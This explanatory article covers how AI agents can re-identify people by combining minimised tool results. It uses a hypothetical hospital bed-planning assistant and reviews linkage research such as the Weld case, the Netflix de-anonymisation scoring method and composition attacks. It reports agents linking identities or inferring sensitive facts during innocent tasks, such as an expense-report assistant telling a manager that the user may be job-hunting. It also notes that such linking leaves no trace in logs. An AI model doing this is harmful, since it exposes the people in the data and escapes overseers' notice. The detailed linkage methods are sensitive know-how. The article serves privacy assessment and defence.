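# Re-identification by AI agents that combine minimised data across tool calls

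## Minimised data, tool calls and re-identification

Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the person it describes. Organisations that hold personal data usually guard against it by minimising the data, which means cutting each record down to what a stated purpose needs, for example by dropping names or replacing ages with age bands. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling outside programs, known as tools, such as databases and search engines. Each tool call consists of the model's request and the result. A single task can take many calls, which complicates minimisation because results that identify nobody separately may identify someone when combined.

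A hypothetical hospital has a registry of 200,000 people. Its planning assistant is an agent with four tools, which return a patient's age band, home district, admission week and diagnosis group, but never a name.

### One request, step by step

A bed planner asks the assistant why a patient's stay on the rehabilitation ward has overrun and where the patient could go next. The planner identifies the stay by a code, a random string that the ward system uses in place of a name. The model reads the request and a description of each tool, then writes a structured call to the age-band tool with the code as its argument. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result, "30–39", to the conversation. Suitable places depend on where the patient lives, so the model next calls the district tool and gets "Harbour". It also retrieves the admission week (the second week of January) to work out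 the overrun, and the diagnosis group (nervous system) to choose the kind of care.

Each of those results is a de-identified snapshot, meaning the minimised data one call returns about a person or group at one moment. Together they describe somebody in their thirties from Harbour who entered hospital in a particular week with a neurological condition. The matching count, meaning the number of people in the registry who fit everything disclosed so far, has fallen with every call and may now be one. If the assistant can also search the web, it could find the person's name in a local news story about a Harbour teacher who fell ill that January. The news story is auxiliary data, which is information from outside the de-identified records. Matching the story to those records on the facts they share is a linkage attack.

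Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the same cycle in general terms: the model emits a call, the host software runs it, and the returned observation can influence the reasoning that follows. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, write it as

o<sub>i+1</sub> ~ A(I, o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>i</sub>)

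where A is the agent, I the user's instruction and each o a tool result. The next result depends on the instruction and on every result before it. This makes an agent different from someone who receives a fixed file, because it can choose each new query in the light of what the earlier ones returned.

Tool results accumulate because a language model's input on each turn contains the whole earlier conversation, including those results, plus whatever is new. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response. According to Anthropic, the window holds up to a million tokens (fragments of words) in some models. The planner's four facts take up a few dozen tokens, so there is room for all of them together.

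Anthropic documents one feature that lets developers delete old tool results from the conversation and another that runs a chain of calls inside a script, so that the intermediate results never enter the conversation. Both are meant to save space, and deletion helps privacy only if the model has not already copied the facts somewhere else. A third technique, compaction, replaces a long conversation with what Anthropic calls a "high-fidelity summary", which may well preserve the patient's description after the raw results are gone. In *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a set of privacy tests for agents in business workflows, agents that wrote tickets, notes and handoff summaries for other people often reworked earlier context into full descriptions, although the recipient usually needed only a status, a priority or a next step. The hospital's transfer request is such a document, and all four facts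 could easily end up in one sentence of it.

### What each form of minimisation leaves behind

Removing direct identifiers, such as names, addresses and record numbers, still leaves quasi-identifiers, such as birth dates and postcodes, which can help to single a person out when combined. The best-known demonstration is in *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002). A Massachusetts agency had shared medical records that it believed to be anonymous, covering about 135,000 state employees and their families. They included the records of the state's governor, William Weld. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars. Six people on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postal area.

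A pseudonym replaces the identifier with a code that ties records together, which simply removing the identifier would not do. European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* notes that pseudonyms help to keep data confidential but can also make records easier to link. The hospital's stay code, for example, joins four facts that would otherwise be unconnected into one patient's record.

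Generalisation replaces exact values with coarser ones, such as an age band or a district. Each of these covers many people, but the group that matches several of them can still be small. Data holders often combine generalisation with suppression, which removes outlying records that no reasonable band would hide.

Group totals can reveal an individual's data even though they contain no individual rows. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. According to an internal report, it has six engineers, and five of them form a product team costing €480,000. The sixth therefore earns €70,000. An agent with two reporting tools could do this subtraction without anyone having planned for it.

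Adding noise means changing values at random, by a small amount, before release. The approximate values may still be enough for linkage, and the EDPB warns that it is typically difficult to tell whether the errors are large enough to prevent it. Differential privacy is a formal method that limits how much any one person's record can change the distribution of the outputs. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agent privacy, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that for an agent this limit has to cover the whole session, meaning all the calls made for one conversation or task under one login. They list accounting for the limit across a session as an open problem.

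### k-anonymity

A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values that appears in it appears in at least k rows. Here is a small one with k = 2, where the quasi-identifiers are the first three columns:

| Age band | District | Admission week | Diagnosis group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | Harbour | 2 | Nervous system |
| 30–39 | Harbour | 2 | Injury |
| 60–69 | Hillside | 5 | Heart disease |
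| 60–69 | Hillside | 5 | Heart disease |

Someone may know that a neighbour in her thirties from Harbour went into hospital in week 2, but they cannot tell from this table which of the top two rows is hers. In the definition, k is a count of rows in one released table. k also stands for the matching count, which is a count of people in a reference population such as the hospital's 200,000.

Sweeney states that the protection depends on the data holder being able to work out which columns also appear in outside sources. The protection also applies to only one release at a time. Sweeney constructs two 2-anonymous tables from the same twelve patients, one with blurred postcodes and the other with blurred birth years. Both tables list the patients' medical problems, and joining them on that column restores the detail that each had hidden. Two patients then become unique, a white man born in 1964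 and a white woman born in 1965, each now with a full postcode.

Sweeney's remedy is either to base every later release on the first one, or to treat every column already released as a quasi-identifier in later releases. The hospital would have to limit what the diagnosis tool returns based on what the age, district and admission tools have already returned. Four tools that share no record of their past results cannot do this, even if their designers carefully minimised what each one returns.

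### Naming a person, inferring a fact, confirming presence

Most people think of re-identification as naming someone. *From t-closeness to differential privacy and vice versa in data anonymization* (2015) calls this identity disclosure, in which an intruder works out whose confidential values a record contains. European regulators set a lower threshold. The EDPB defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently, even without knowing their names. Its example is a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. By that definition, the planning assistant has identified the patient as soon as the matching count reaches one, with or without the news story. The EDPB's guidelines are still a draft, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026)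 reports that their consultation period ran to 30 October 2026.

Attribute inference means working out an undisclosed fact about a person, such as an illness or an income, and it can succeed even when nobody can identify the person's record. Nobody can tell which of the bottom two rows in the table above belongs to a given Hillside patient, but both list heart disease, so the diagnosis is still revealed. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) calls this a lack of diversity. Sweeney's own example of a 2-anonymous table has the same flaw, since two women in it match on race, birth year and postal area, and both have hypertension.

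A guess about a person doesn't count if it comes from a general pattern rather than from that person's data. For example, a bank might learn from old loan data that people with certain characteristics tend to default, and apply that to a new customer who was never in the data. For harder cases, the EDPB suggests removing the person's own records, producing the minimised data again, and checking whether the inference still works. If it does, it came from the population at large.

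Membership inference means learning only that a person is in a dataset. For a psychiatric clinic's registry, that alone would be a disclosure, and it can also allow further inferences. The EDPB describes a chart of diagnoses grouped by sex, birth year and shortened postcode. A reader who knows those three facts about an acquaintance, and knows that the acquaintance is in the chart, can infer the diagnosis. The chart is much less useful to a reader who doesn't know the acquaintance is in it.

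### Who does the linking

A user may explicitly ask an agent to re-identify someone. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built the InferLink benchmark, which covers this case and a more innocent one. Each test item consists of two small tables, one anonymised and one not, with exactly one person in both. In the explicit version, the user asks the agent either to find anyone who appears in both tables or to track down a particular customer suspected of posting anonymous reviews. At the hospital, a member of staff might similarly ask which patient on the ward is the teacher from the news.

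The innocent version uses the same tables with a different request. The user asks whether customers who write reviews spend more over time, which requires both tables but no identities. Agents sometimes still matched the individual who appeared in both. Ko and colleagues call the general failure inference-driven linkage, and describe it as a possible by-product of ordinary helpful analysis. The bed planner's request was also innocent, since the planner wanted a transfer and never asked who the patient was.

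Qiao and colleagues study the same kind of accident with inferred facts in place of names. In their example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant reads a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It concludes that the user may be looking for a new job, and writes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager. They define the risk as a sensitive conclusion that no single tool result supports but some combination of two or more does. The example involves no attacker, so a system can carry this risk even if its staff are well-meaning and have no motive to identify patients. The EDPB cautions against relying on lack of motivation, partly because identification can happen by accident.

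The linking can also take place outside the organisation. Lahjouji and Colaco use the standard term "honest but curious" for a data or tool provider that follows the agreed protocol while trying to learn more than it should. A company that hosts the hospital's language model is well placed to do this. Each turn sends it the accumulated conversation, so it receives all four facts even if a different department runs each tool. A search provider receives only the queries, but the agent writes them and may include details from the other tools. The advertising industry offers a precedent. In another of the EDPB's examples, several websites send one advertising firm a list of pages visited, under a pseudonym derived from the visitor's device. The firm joins the visits into one profile per person without receiving names or email addresses.

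The data's legal status also depends on the provider's role. Under the EDPB's draft, a provider acting on the hospital's behalf must treat the results as personal data whenever the hospital could identify the patients. For a provider that sets its own purposes, the assessment starts with whether that provider could identify them.

### Capability and notice

Two questions decide how much all this matters in practice: can a capable agent do it, and would anyone notice?

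Ko and colleagues argue that removing names used to work mainly because re-identification took specialist knowledge, purpose-built algorithms and patient checking by hand. Agents now do much of that work. In one test on film ratings, an agent with plain-language instructions beat the classic hand-built method by 79 per cent to 56 per cent when only two ratings were available. The EDPB also expects agents to reduce the time and cost of known techniques. Neither source shows what an agent could do with the hospital's four fields, which depends on how many people have the same values in those fields.

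By default, re-identification seems likely to go unnoticed. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to systems built on the protocol, notes that it has no built-in audit trail. The catalogue also lists the derivation of private facts from individually innocuous sources as a separate threat. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, name limits on aggregation as one of the main unresolved gaps. Better logging would help only partly, because the model links data between calls. A log of the planner's session would show four permitted calls and a sensible transfer proposal whether or not the model had identified the patient.

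## Listing the fields that can identify people

Anyone judging a set of tools should first list every field the tools can return and mark the ones that could help single somebody out. The list should include fields that people rarely think of as personal data, such as codes, timestamps and free-text notes. At the hospital, the list has an age band, a district, an admission week, a diagnosis group and the stay code that links them.

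Marking which fields can identify people is harder than listing the fields, because no field is identifying in itself. How well a field identifies someone depends on how many people share the same value and on what outsiders already know. Researchers have measured both for more than twenty-five years, mostly by carrying out linkage attacks.

### Birth date, sex and postcode

Sweeney could match Governor Weld's medical record to the Cambridge voter list because both files held birth date, sex and ZIP code (the US postcode). *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) explains why such a match tends to identify one person. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, but the list had only 54,805 voters. Most combinations therefore matched no one, and many of the rest matched only one voter.

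She then used the 1990 census to make an estimate for the whole country. For each age group in each ZIP code, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. The ages 19 to 24 span six years, for example, which gives 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had at most 4,380 residents of those ages, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and if it had more, she counted none. The total came to 87.1 per cent of the population.

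Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 63.3 per cent from the 2000 census, and 61 per cent from the 1990 census that Sweeney had used. He began with the number of people of each sex and year of age in each ZIP code, and assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If n people share a sex, a ZIP code and a birth year, the expected number whose birthday nobody else in the group shares is

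f<sub>1</sub>(n) = n × (364/365)<sup>n−1</sup>

For someone under 50, the median group has about 200 people, and the formula makes 58 per cent of such a group unique.

Golle could not fully explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that the coarser age data in the 1990 census contributed. Sweeney's counting rule is probably a bigger cause. When there are as many residents as combinations, the rule counts everybody as unique, but only about 37 per cent would be unique if people were spread across the combinations at random. A rough calculation on John D. Cook's blog, which assumes 25,000 people in a ZIP code and 56,940 combinations, gives about 64 per cent. Golle's figure is safer to use, though Sweeney's remains popular. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, for example, repeat it at the start of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

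The two estimates agree much better about what happens when the data get coarser.

| Fields disclosed, along with sex | Unique, according to Sweeney (1990 census) | Unique, according to Golle (2000 census) |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code, full birth date | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| ZIP code, birth month and year | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| ZIP code, birth year | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| County, full birth date | 18.1% | 14.8% |
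| County, birth month and year | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Dropping the day of birth but keeping the full ZIP code cuts the share of people who are unique from a clear majority to about 4 per cent.

People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. When county, sex and full birth date are known, 14.8 per cent of people are unique, and Golle found that 43.6 per cent are in groups of five or fewer. Among people over 60, the share in such small groups was 63 per cent. The risk is fairly even up to the age of 50 and then climbs quickly, so it is likely to be higher than the national average in a hospital with many elderly patients.

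### The Netflix method

Joining two tables on exact values fails if even one value is wrong. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, devised an attack that tolerates errors and tested it on Netflix data. In October 2006, Netflix had published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each record held only films, ratings and dates. Netflix assured contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, because it had released a small sample and altered some of the data.

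The attacker starts with a few facts about a target, such as films the person has talked about at work, roughly how much they liked them and roughly when they saw them. The algorithm then scores every record in the dataset:

Score = Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 / log n<sub>i</sub>) × (e<sup>−|Δr<sub>i</sub>|/1.5</sup> + e<sup>−|Δd<sub>i</sub>|/30</sup>)

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. For film i, n<sub>i</sub> is the number of subscribers who rated it, Δr<sub>i</sub> is the difference in stars between the attacker's information and the record, and Δd<sub>i</sub> is the difference in days. (The paper prints the exponents without the minus signs and absolute values, but the score can't reward closeness without them.)

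The factor 1 / log n<sub>i</sub> gives rare films more weight. A film that 100 people rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 people rated. The exponentials make the score tolerant of errors. A perfect match on rating and date contributes 2 before weighting, and a match that is off by one star and two weeks still contributes about 1.1. A completely wrong fact adds little, but it doesn't eliminate the record.

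The algorithm then checks that the best record stands out. It divides the gap between the highest and second-highest scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, and reports no match if the result is below 1.5. The check is needed because Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the target's record might not be there. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the safeguard by running the attack on a record, then deleting the record and running the attack again. With high probability, the algorithm found the record the first time and reported no match the second time.

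The attack needed very little information. It singled out 99 per cent of records using eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates that could be up to 14 days out. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68 per cent. An attacker with no dates needed to know about less popular films. Knowing six out of eight films outside the 500 most rated was enough to single out 84 per cent of subscribers. Ratings of such films were common, with 90 per cent of subscribers having rated at least five.

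To attach names to Netflix records, Narayanan and Shmatikov used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). They used only a few dozen users because the site's terms restrict automated collection. Two users matched Netflix records, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches independently, but gaps that large are hard to attribute to chance. One of the matched records contained strong opinions on political and religious films that the user had not rated publicly.

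This result makes identifying fields harder to list. Any film can become a quasi-identifier if the attacker happens to know that the target watched it. No single film would otherwise count as one, because most films received the same rating from hundreds of subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore reject the usual division of columns into quasi-identifiers, which need protection from linkage, and sensitive values, which the attacker is assumed not to know. The hospital's diagnosis group belongs in both categories, because a neighbour might want to learn it and a colleague who already knows it could use it to find the record.

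### Places and purchases

Like film ratings, records of where people go and what they buy have a huge number of possible entries, of which each person has only a few. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone location data on 1.5 million people. The data gave each person's position by the hour, to the nearest antenna. Four such points were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

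de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, did the same with three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. They picked a few purchases at random from one person's record and counted how many records in the dataset contained all of them. If only one did, they counted the person as re-identified. Four purchases, each with only the shop and the day, singled out 90 per cent of people. Knowing roughly what each purchase cost raised the share of people singled out by 22 per cent on average. Women and people on high incomes were somewhat easier to single out than men and people on low incomes. The study did not establish why, though the way people divided their time between shops was the factor that best distinguished these groups.

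Making data coarser helps surprisingly little. In the phone study, uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still leave about four-fifths as many people unique. Further facts about a person can also undo the benefit. In the card study, with dates blurred to 15 days, shops merged into clusters of 350 and prices put into broad bins, four purchases singled out fewer than 15 per cent of people, but ten singled out more than 80 per cent.

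The share of people who can be singled out varies with how much they use the service. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four location points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people in phone data from Shenzhen, where many phones were little used. A larger population seems to give little protection. Powar and Beresford's *SoK* (2023), which classifies 94 published attacks, cites a study in which four points singled out 93 per cent of 60 million people. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts the lower bound for that share at 22 per cent, more than four times the 5 per cent that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

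A hospital tool would reveal a single point of this kind if it returned one admission week, and a whole trace if it returned every appointment a patient attended in five years.

### Is a match in a sample the right person?

A record may be unique in a released dataset and still fit several people outside it. Some statisticians and companies therefore argue that an attacker can never be sure of a match. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) illustrates this argument with an imaginary insurer that publishes records on 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the other 99,000 customers.

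Rocher and colleagues answer by calculating how likely the match is to be right. Let p be the probability that a random member of the population has a given combination of values, and n the size of the population. The chance that the person is unique in the population, written ξ, and the chance that a match is correct, written κ, are

ξ = (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup> and κ = (1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>) / (np)

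κ is higher than ξ because even a guess between two or three people is sometimes right. The difficulty is to estimate p from a small sample, in which most combinations appear once or never. Their model learns how common each value is and how strongly each pair of fields goes together, which a sample can show, and then combines the two using a Gaussian copula, a standard way of joining separate distributions. They tested it on 210 populations built from census and survey data. When they trained it on 1 per cent samples and picked out the people it rated more than 95 per cent likely to be unique, fewer than 7 per cent of them on average turned out not to be.

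For Weld, the model gives a 58 per cent chance that he was unique and a 77 per cent chance that the match was correct. Adding that he had five children would have raised the chance of a correct match to 99.8 per cent. Sweeney could also be certain that Weld was in both files because, as Powar and Beresford recount, his hospital stay had been in the news and photographers had shown him voting.

The best-known figure from the 2019 work by Rocher and colleagues is that 15 demographic facts would correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans. They computed it for Massachusetts, assuming an attacker who knows all 15 facts correctly. Their model also relies on the sample being random or weighted to resemble the population. Hospital patients usually don't resemble the population, and in such cases they suggest training the model on census data first.

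The sampling argument hardly applies to the hospital, because its tools query the whole registry and a neighbour who saw the ambulance already knows that the patient is in the registry.

A trial on a few hundred people makes an attack look more accurate than it would be on the full registry. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) offer a way to correct for this in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. They use κ for the average success rate over everyone in a population of size n. If four people share the same known facts, each contributes a success rate of 25 per cent. Their formula for κ has two parameters besides n. One is the entropy of the attacker's information, which measures how finely it divides people up on average. The other describes how unevenly people fall into large and small groups. A tester can measure κ at several small population sizes,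 fit the two parameters and use the formula to estimate κ for the full registry.

In one example, an attack that is right 99 per cent of the time among 100 people and 80 per cent among 1,000 would be right only about 21 per cent of the time among 10,000. Across 476 curves of accuracy against population size, forecasts for populations ten times larger had a typical error of 5.1 percentage points. The theory covers only exact matching, but the formula also worked on film-like sparse data and on machine-learning methods such as face recognition. Some attacks lose accuracy much more slowly than in this example. *Expanding the attack surface* reports only a slow decline for an attack that profiles people's locations and grocery shopping.

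### From a unique record to a name

Sweeney noted in 2000 that a record can be unique without anyone knowing whose it is. Someone still has to link it to a source that contains names, and such sources have gaps. Barth-Jones, a critic of the Weld example whom Powar and Beresford discuss, calls the assumption that these sources are complete "the myth of the perfect population register". The Cambridge voter list left out unregistered residents, so a man who looked unique on the list might have shared his details with a neighbour who wasn't on it.

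The available registers also differ by country and profession. Many US states provide voter lists. In Canada, according to *De-identifying a public use microdata file*, an attacker could more easily build registers of particular groups, such as doctors, lawyers, civil servants and homeowners. A Canadian hospital's tools might therefore expose a lawyer more than a shop worker with an otherwise similar record.

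Sweeney's later work shows that a unique combination of fields does not always lead to a name. Her team studied 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had put their genetic and health information online. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, according to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). Using voter lists and other public records, the team named 241 of these, or 42 per cent, which is well below either national estimate of uniqueness. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* puts the accuracy of those names at 84 to 97 per cent, with the higher figure counting nicknames as matches.

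An attacker who already has someone in mind doesn't need a register. Powar and Beresford distinguish targeted attacks, which look for a particular person, from opportunistic ones, which look for anyone. A targeted attacker must know that the person is in the data, as Sweeney knew Weld was. An opportunist can search for the most unusual records. A hospital employee who is curious about a colleague has a target and plenty of background knowledge. Under the EDPB's definition, singling out a patient counts as identification even before anyone finds a name.

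A further objection is that most of the data researchers attacked had not been properly de-identified. Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 re-identification attacks in 2011 and found that only two involved data de-identified to an existing standard. Of those two, the attack on health data re-identified about 0.013 per cent of records. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, likewise argues in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that Sweeney's genome work is not "an indictment of de-identification".

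This objection is largely right for short demographic records. Golle's figures show that most people are no longer unique when a birth year replaces the full birth date, and competent de-identification would make that change. The objection is much weaker for long histories, where the card study found that even severe blurring fails once the attacker knows ten purchases. It also offers limited reassurance about tools, because a standard normally applies to a whole release, and a designer who has carefully minimised each tool's output may never have assessed what the tools reveal together.

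### Marking the list

Rare values need the closest look, and an average for the whole field can hide them. Sweeney describes a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than twelve residents under 65. A middle-aged person there would stand out by ZIP code and age alone. She also imagines a children's hospital with only one patient over 45, whom a nurse would remember even if the city had thousands of people that age. An inventory should therefore record the smallest groups in each field as well as its format.

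Exact dates come next because they divide people finely and outsiders tend to know them. Birthdays, accidents and funerals all leave public traces. Repeated events deserve even more attention because each one adds another date to match. The designer should check whether a tool can return a series of dates even when the planner needs only the latest one.

Free text is the hardest to mark because its contents are unpredictable. In 2006 AOL released search logs in which numbers replaced the users' names. The queries contained places, surnames and personal worries, and reporters at the *New York Times* used them to find one user. People had to read those queries, and the Netflix method needed data already arranged in columns. Lermen and colleagues describe how language models remove these requirements. A model extracts facts such as interests, job history and writing style from raw text. The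 attacker then searches for people with similar profiles and has a model compare the best candidates. A field called "notes" should therefore get the strongest mark on the list unless someone has checked what staff write in it.

Applied to the hospital, the inventory might look like this:

| Field | Who outside might know it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Age band | Almost anyone who knows the patient | Bands with few patients, such as 90 and over |
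| District | Neighbours, colleagues, readers of local news | Small districts, or ones with an unusual age mix |
| Admission week | Family, employer, witnesses to an accident | Quiet weeks, and whether the tool also returns earlier admissions |
| Diagnosis group | Family, close colleagues, sometimes the press | Rare conditions, and groups that are revealing in themselves |
| Stay code | Ward staff | Whether the same code appears in other systems or on later stays |

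The stay code describes nothing about the patient, so an inventory limited to personal characteristics would miss it.

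## Counting the people who still match after each call

An inventory shows which fields could identify a patient. Whether a session has identified one depends on the matching count, the number of people who fit all of the session's results. An organisation that holds the full registry can compute this count exactly.

### One call, then the whole session

Suppose the hospital's age-band tool also returns the patient's sex, which the bed planner needs because the wards are single-sex. Its first result is "30–39, female". Let G<sub>1</sub> be the set of people in the registry who fit that result. The matching count for the call is the size of G<sub>1</sub>. After T calls about the same patient, the count is

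k = |G<sub>1</sub> ∩ G<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ G<sub>T</sub>|

which is the number of people who belong to every one of the groups. It can't be larger than the smallest group, but it can be as low as one even if each group contains thousands.

The table below shows how many people still match after each of the hospital's four calls. It assumes that each of the 200,000 people in the registry had one admission during the year, that admissions were spread evenly over the weeks, and that the four fields are unrelated.

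| Result | Share of registry that fits | People who fit this result alone | Other people expected to fit all results so far | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age band and sex | 1 in 16 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 4.0 |
| District | 1 in 20 | 10,000 | 625 | 4.3 |
| Admission week | 1 in 52 | 3,846 | 12 | 5.7 |
| Diagnosis group | 1 in 15 | 13,333 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

Each result alone matches at least 3,800 people. All four together match one person in 16 × 20 × 52 × 15 = 249,600, so the expected number of matches among the other 199,999 patients in the registry is 0.8. Under the uniqueness formula from Rocher and colleagues, the patient is the only match with probability (1 − 1/249,600)<sup>199,999</sup>, or about 45 per cent. Their formula for the probability that a match is correct gives 69 per cent.

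The order of the calls affects which one seems responsible for the re-identification, but not the final count. Diagnosis group seems responsible here only because it came last.

The final column gives the same calculation in bits. One bit halves a group, so picking out one person from 200,000 takes log<sub>2</sub>(200,000), or about 17.6 bits. A result that fits 1 person in 16 supplies log<sub>2</sub>(16) = 4 bits. Bits are convenient because those from unrelated fields can be added. The four results supply 17.9 bits in total, slightly more than the 17.6 needed.

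### When the fields are related

Fields in real records are usually related, so the correct calculation multiplies the number of people who still match by the share of those people who fit the new result, rather than by the share of the whole registry who fit it.

After three calls, about 12 other women match the patient. Nervous-system conditions account for 1 in 15 patients overall, but if most of those patients are elderly, perhaps only 1 in 60 women in their thirties has such a diagnosis. The expected number of other matches would then fall to 0.2, and the chance that the patient is unique would rise from 45 to 82 per cent. A pregnancy-care diagnosis would make her harder to identify. That group might also cover 1 in 15 patients overall, but 1 in 3 women in their thirties. About four others would then match, and the chance that she is unique would be only 2 per cent.

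A designer therefore can't give each tool a fixed number of bits and add them up. The diagnosis supplies 3.9 bits to someone who knows nothing else about the patient, but 5.9 bits to someone who already knows she is a woman in her thirties. In a similar example from *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a female chief executive aged 30 is easier to identify than a male one aged 50, although neither their sexes nor their ages are rare.

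Counting directly in the registry avoids the problem, because the real records already contain these relationships. The counter has to count people rather than admissions, or a patient with five stays will be counted as five people. It should also take into account calls that return nothing, since "no record in the cancer clinic" rules people out too. The model should not see the count, because learning that exactly one patient matches is itself a disclosure.

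Designers who have only a sample of the population can use the model by Rocher and colleagues to estimate what share of the whole population is unique. In census data on three million Americans, birth date, area, marital status and sex made 78.7 per cent of people unique, and the model's estimate was 78.2 per cent. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes a related method that generates an artificial population from the sample, draws an artificial sample from that population, and calculates how often a match between the two would be correct.

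### Why safe releases can be unsafe together

k-anonymity sets a minimum size for each group in a table, but it places no limit on how little the groups in two tables may overlap. A composition attack exploits this by combining tables that different organisations anonymised independently.

Two hospitals in the same city might each publish a table in which every patient shares an age band and district with at least two others. A neighbour knows that a woman attended both hospitals for the same illness. The patients in her age band and district have asthma, epilepsy and migraine in one table, and epilepsy, gallstones and pneumonia in the other. Only epilepsy appears in both, so the neighbour learns that she has it. Sweeney's remedy for repeated releases doesn't help because neither hospital knows what the other has published. Two departments that design their agent tools separately have the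 same problem.

Ideally, a designer could calculate a limit on the combined risk of several releases from the risk of each one. Differential privacy allows this for noisy answers. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), no known measure of absolute risk (how much an attacker could know after a release) allows it. A statistical agency may therefore have to scrap a planned release because of how it interacts with earlier ones, even if it judged each one to be low-risk.

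Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that work in a chain, each passing its output to the next. Each agent i holds some private information, and its output reveals at most ε<sub>i</sub> bits of it. For a chain of N agents, they prove that the final output reveals at most

2<sup>N−1</sup>ε<sub>1</sub> + 2<sup>N−2</sup>ε<sub>2</sub> + … + ε<sub>N</sub>

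bits about all the private information together. If four agents each leak at most one bit, the limit for the chain is 15 bits rather than four. This is a worst-case ceiling, and the proof assumes that the agents' secrets are unrelated to one another. It does mean that a reviewer who has approved each agent separately can't just add up the approved amounts.

### Repeated snapshots of changing data

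A single publisher can cause the same problem by releasing updated versions of one table, as Xiao and Tao showed in *m-Invariance* (2007). In their example, a hospital publishes a table every quarter that covers the previous six months. Bob's group in the first table has two records, one with dyspepsia and one with bronchitis. His group in the next table lists dyspepsia and gastritis. Anyone who knows Bob's age and postcode, and knows that he is in both tables, can conclude that he has dyspepsia.

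Better grouping would not have protected Bob. The only bronchitis record had passed the six-month limit and been removed, so no grouping of the second table could have put bronchitis in his group. Xiao and Tao call this problem "critical absence".

Their solution, m-invariance, imposes two conditions. Every group must contain at least m records, all with different diagnoses. As long as a person stays in the data, every group they are placed in must list the same set of diagnoses. If the real records can't satisfy this, the publisher adds counterfeit ones and states how many there are in each group. An attacker who knows everyone's age, postcode and treatment dates then has at most a 1 in m chance of working out a given person's diagnosis.

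Xiao and Tao tested the idea on census records of American adults. They kept 200,000 people in a table and replaced some of them before each release. They first applied an ordinary rule requiring at least two well-represented sensitive values in every group. Over the whole series, an attacker could work out nearly 100,000 people's occupations with certainty. Requiring ten values reduced that number, but not to zero. With m set to 10 and 5,000 people replaced each time, m-invariance prevented these disclosures and required at most a dozen counterfeits in any release.

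Counterfeit records work better in statistical tables than in agent tools, because a bed planner can't place a patient who doesn't exist. The method also assumes that a person's record stays the same while it remains in the data. *Challenging More Updates* (Li and Zhou, 2008) addresses the harder case where the values change, such as when a patient moves house or gets a new diagnosis.

### What a stable code adds

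Changing values are especially revealing if a stable pseudonym, such as the hospital's stay code, links the snapshots. Suppose the age-band tool returns "30–39, female" for a code in March and "40–49, female" for the same code in April. Each result alone fits about 12,500 people. Together they show that the patient turned 40 during that month, which is true of about 1 in 120 women in the younger band, or roughly 100 people. If an agent checks every day, it learns the exact date of birth that the age band was supposed to hide, and only about three women in the registry will share that date.

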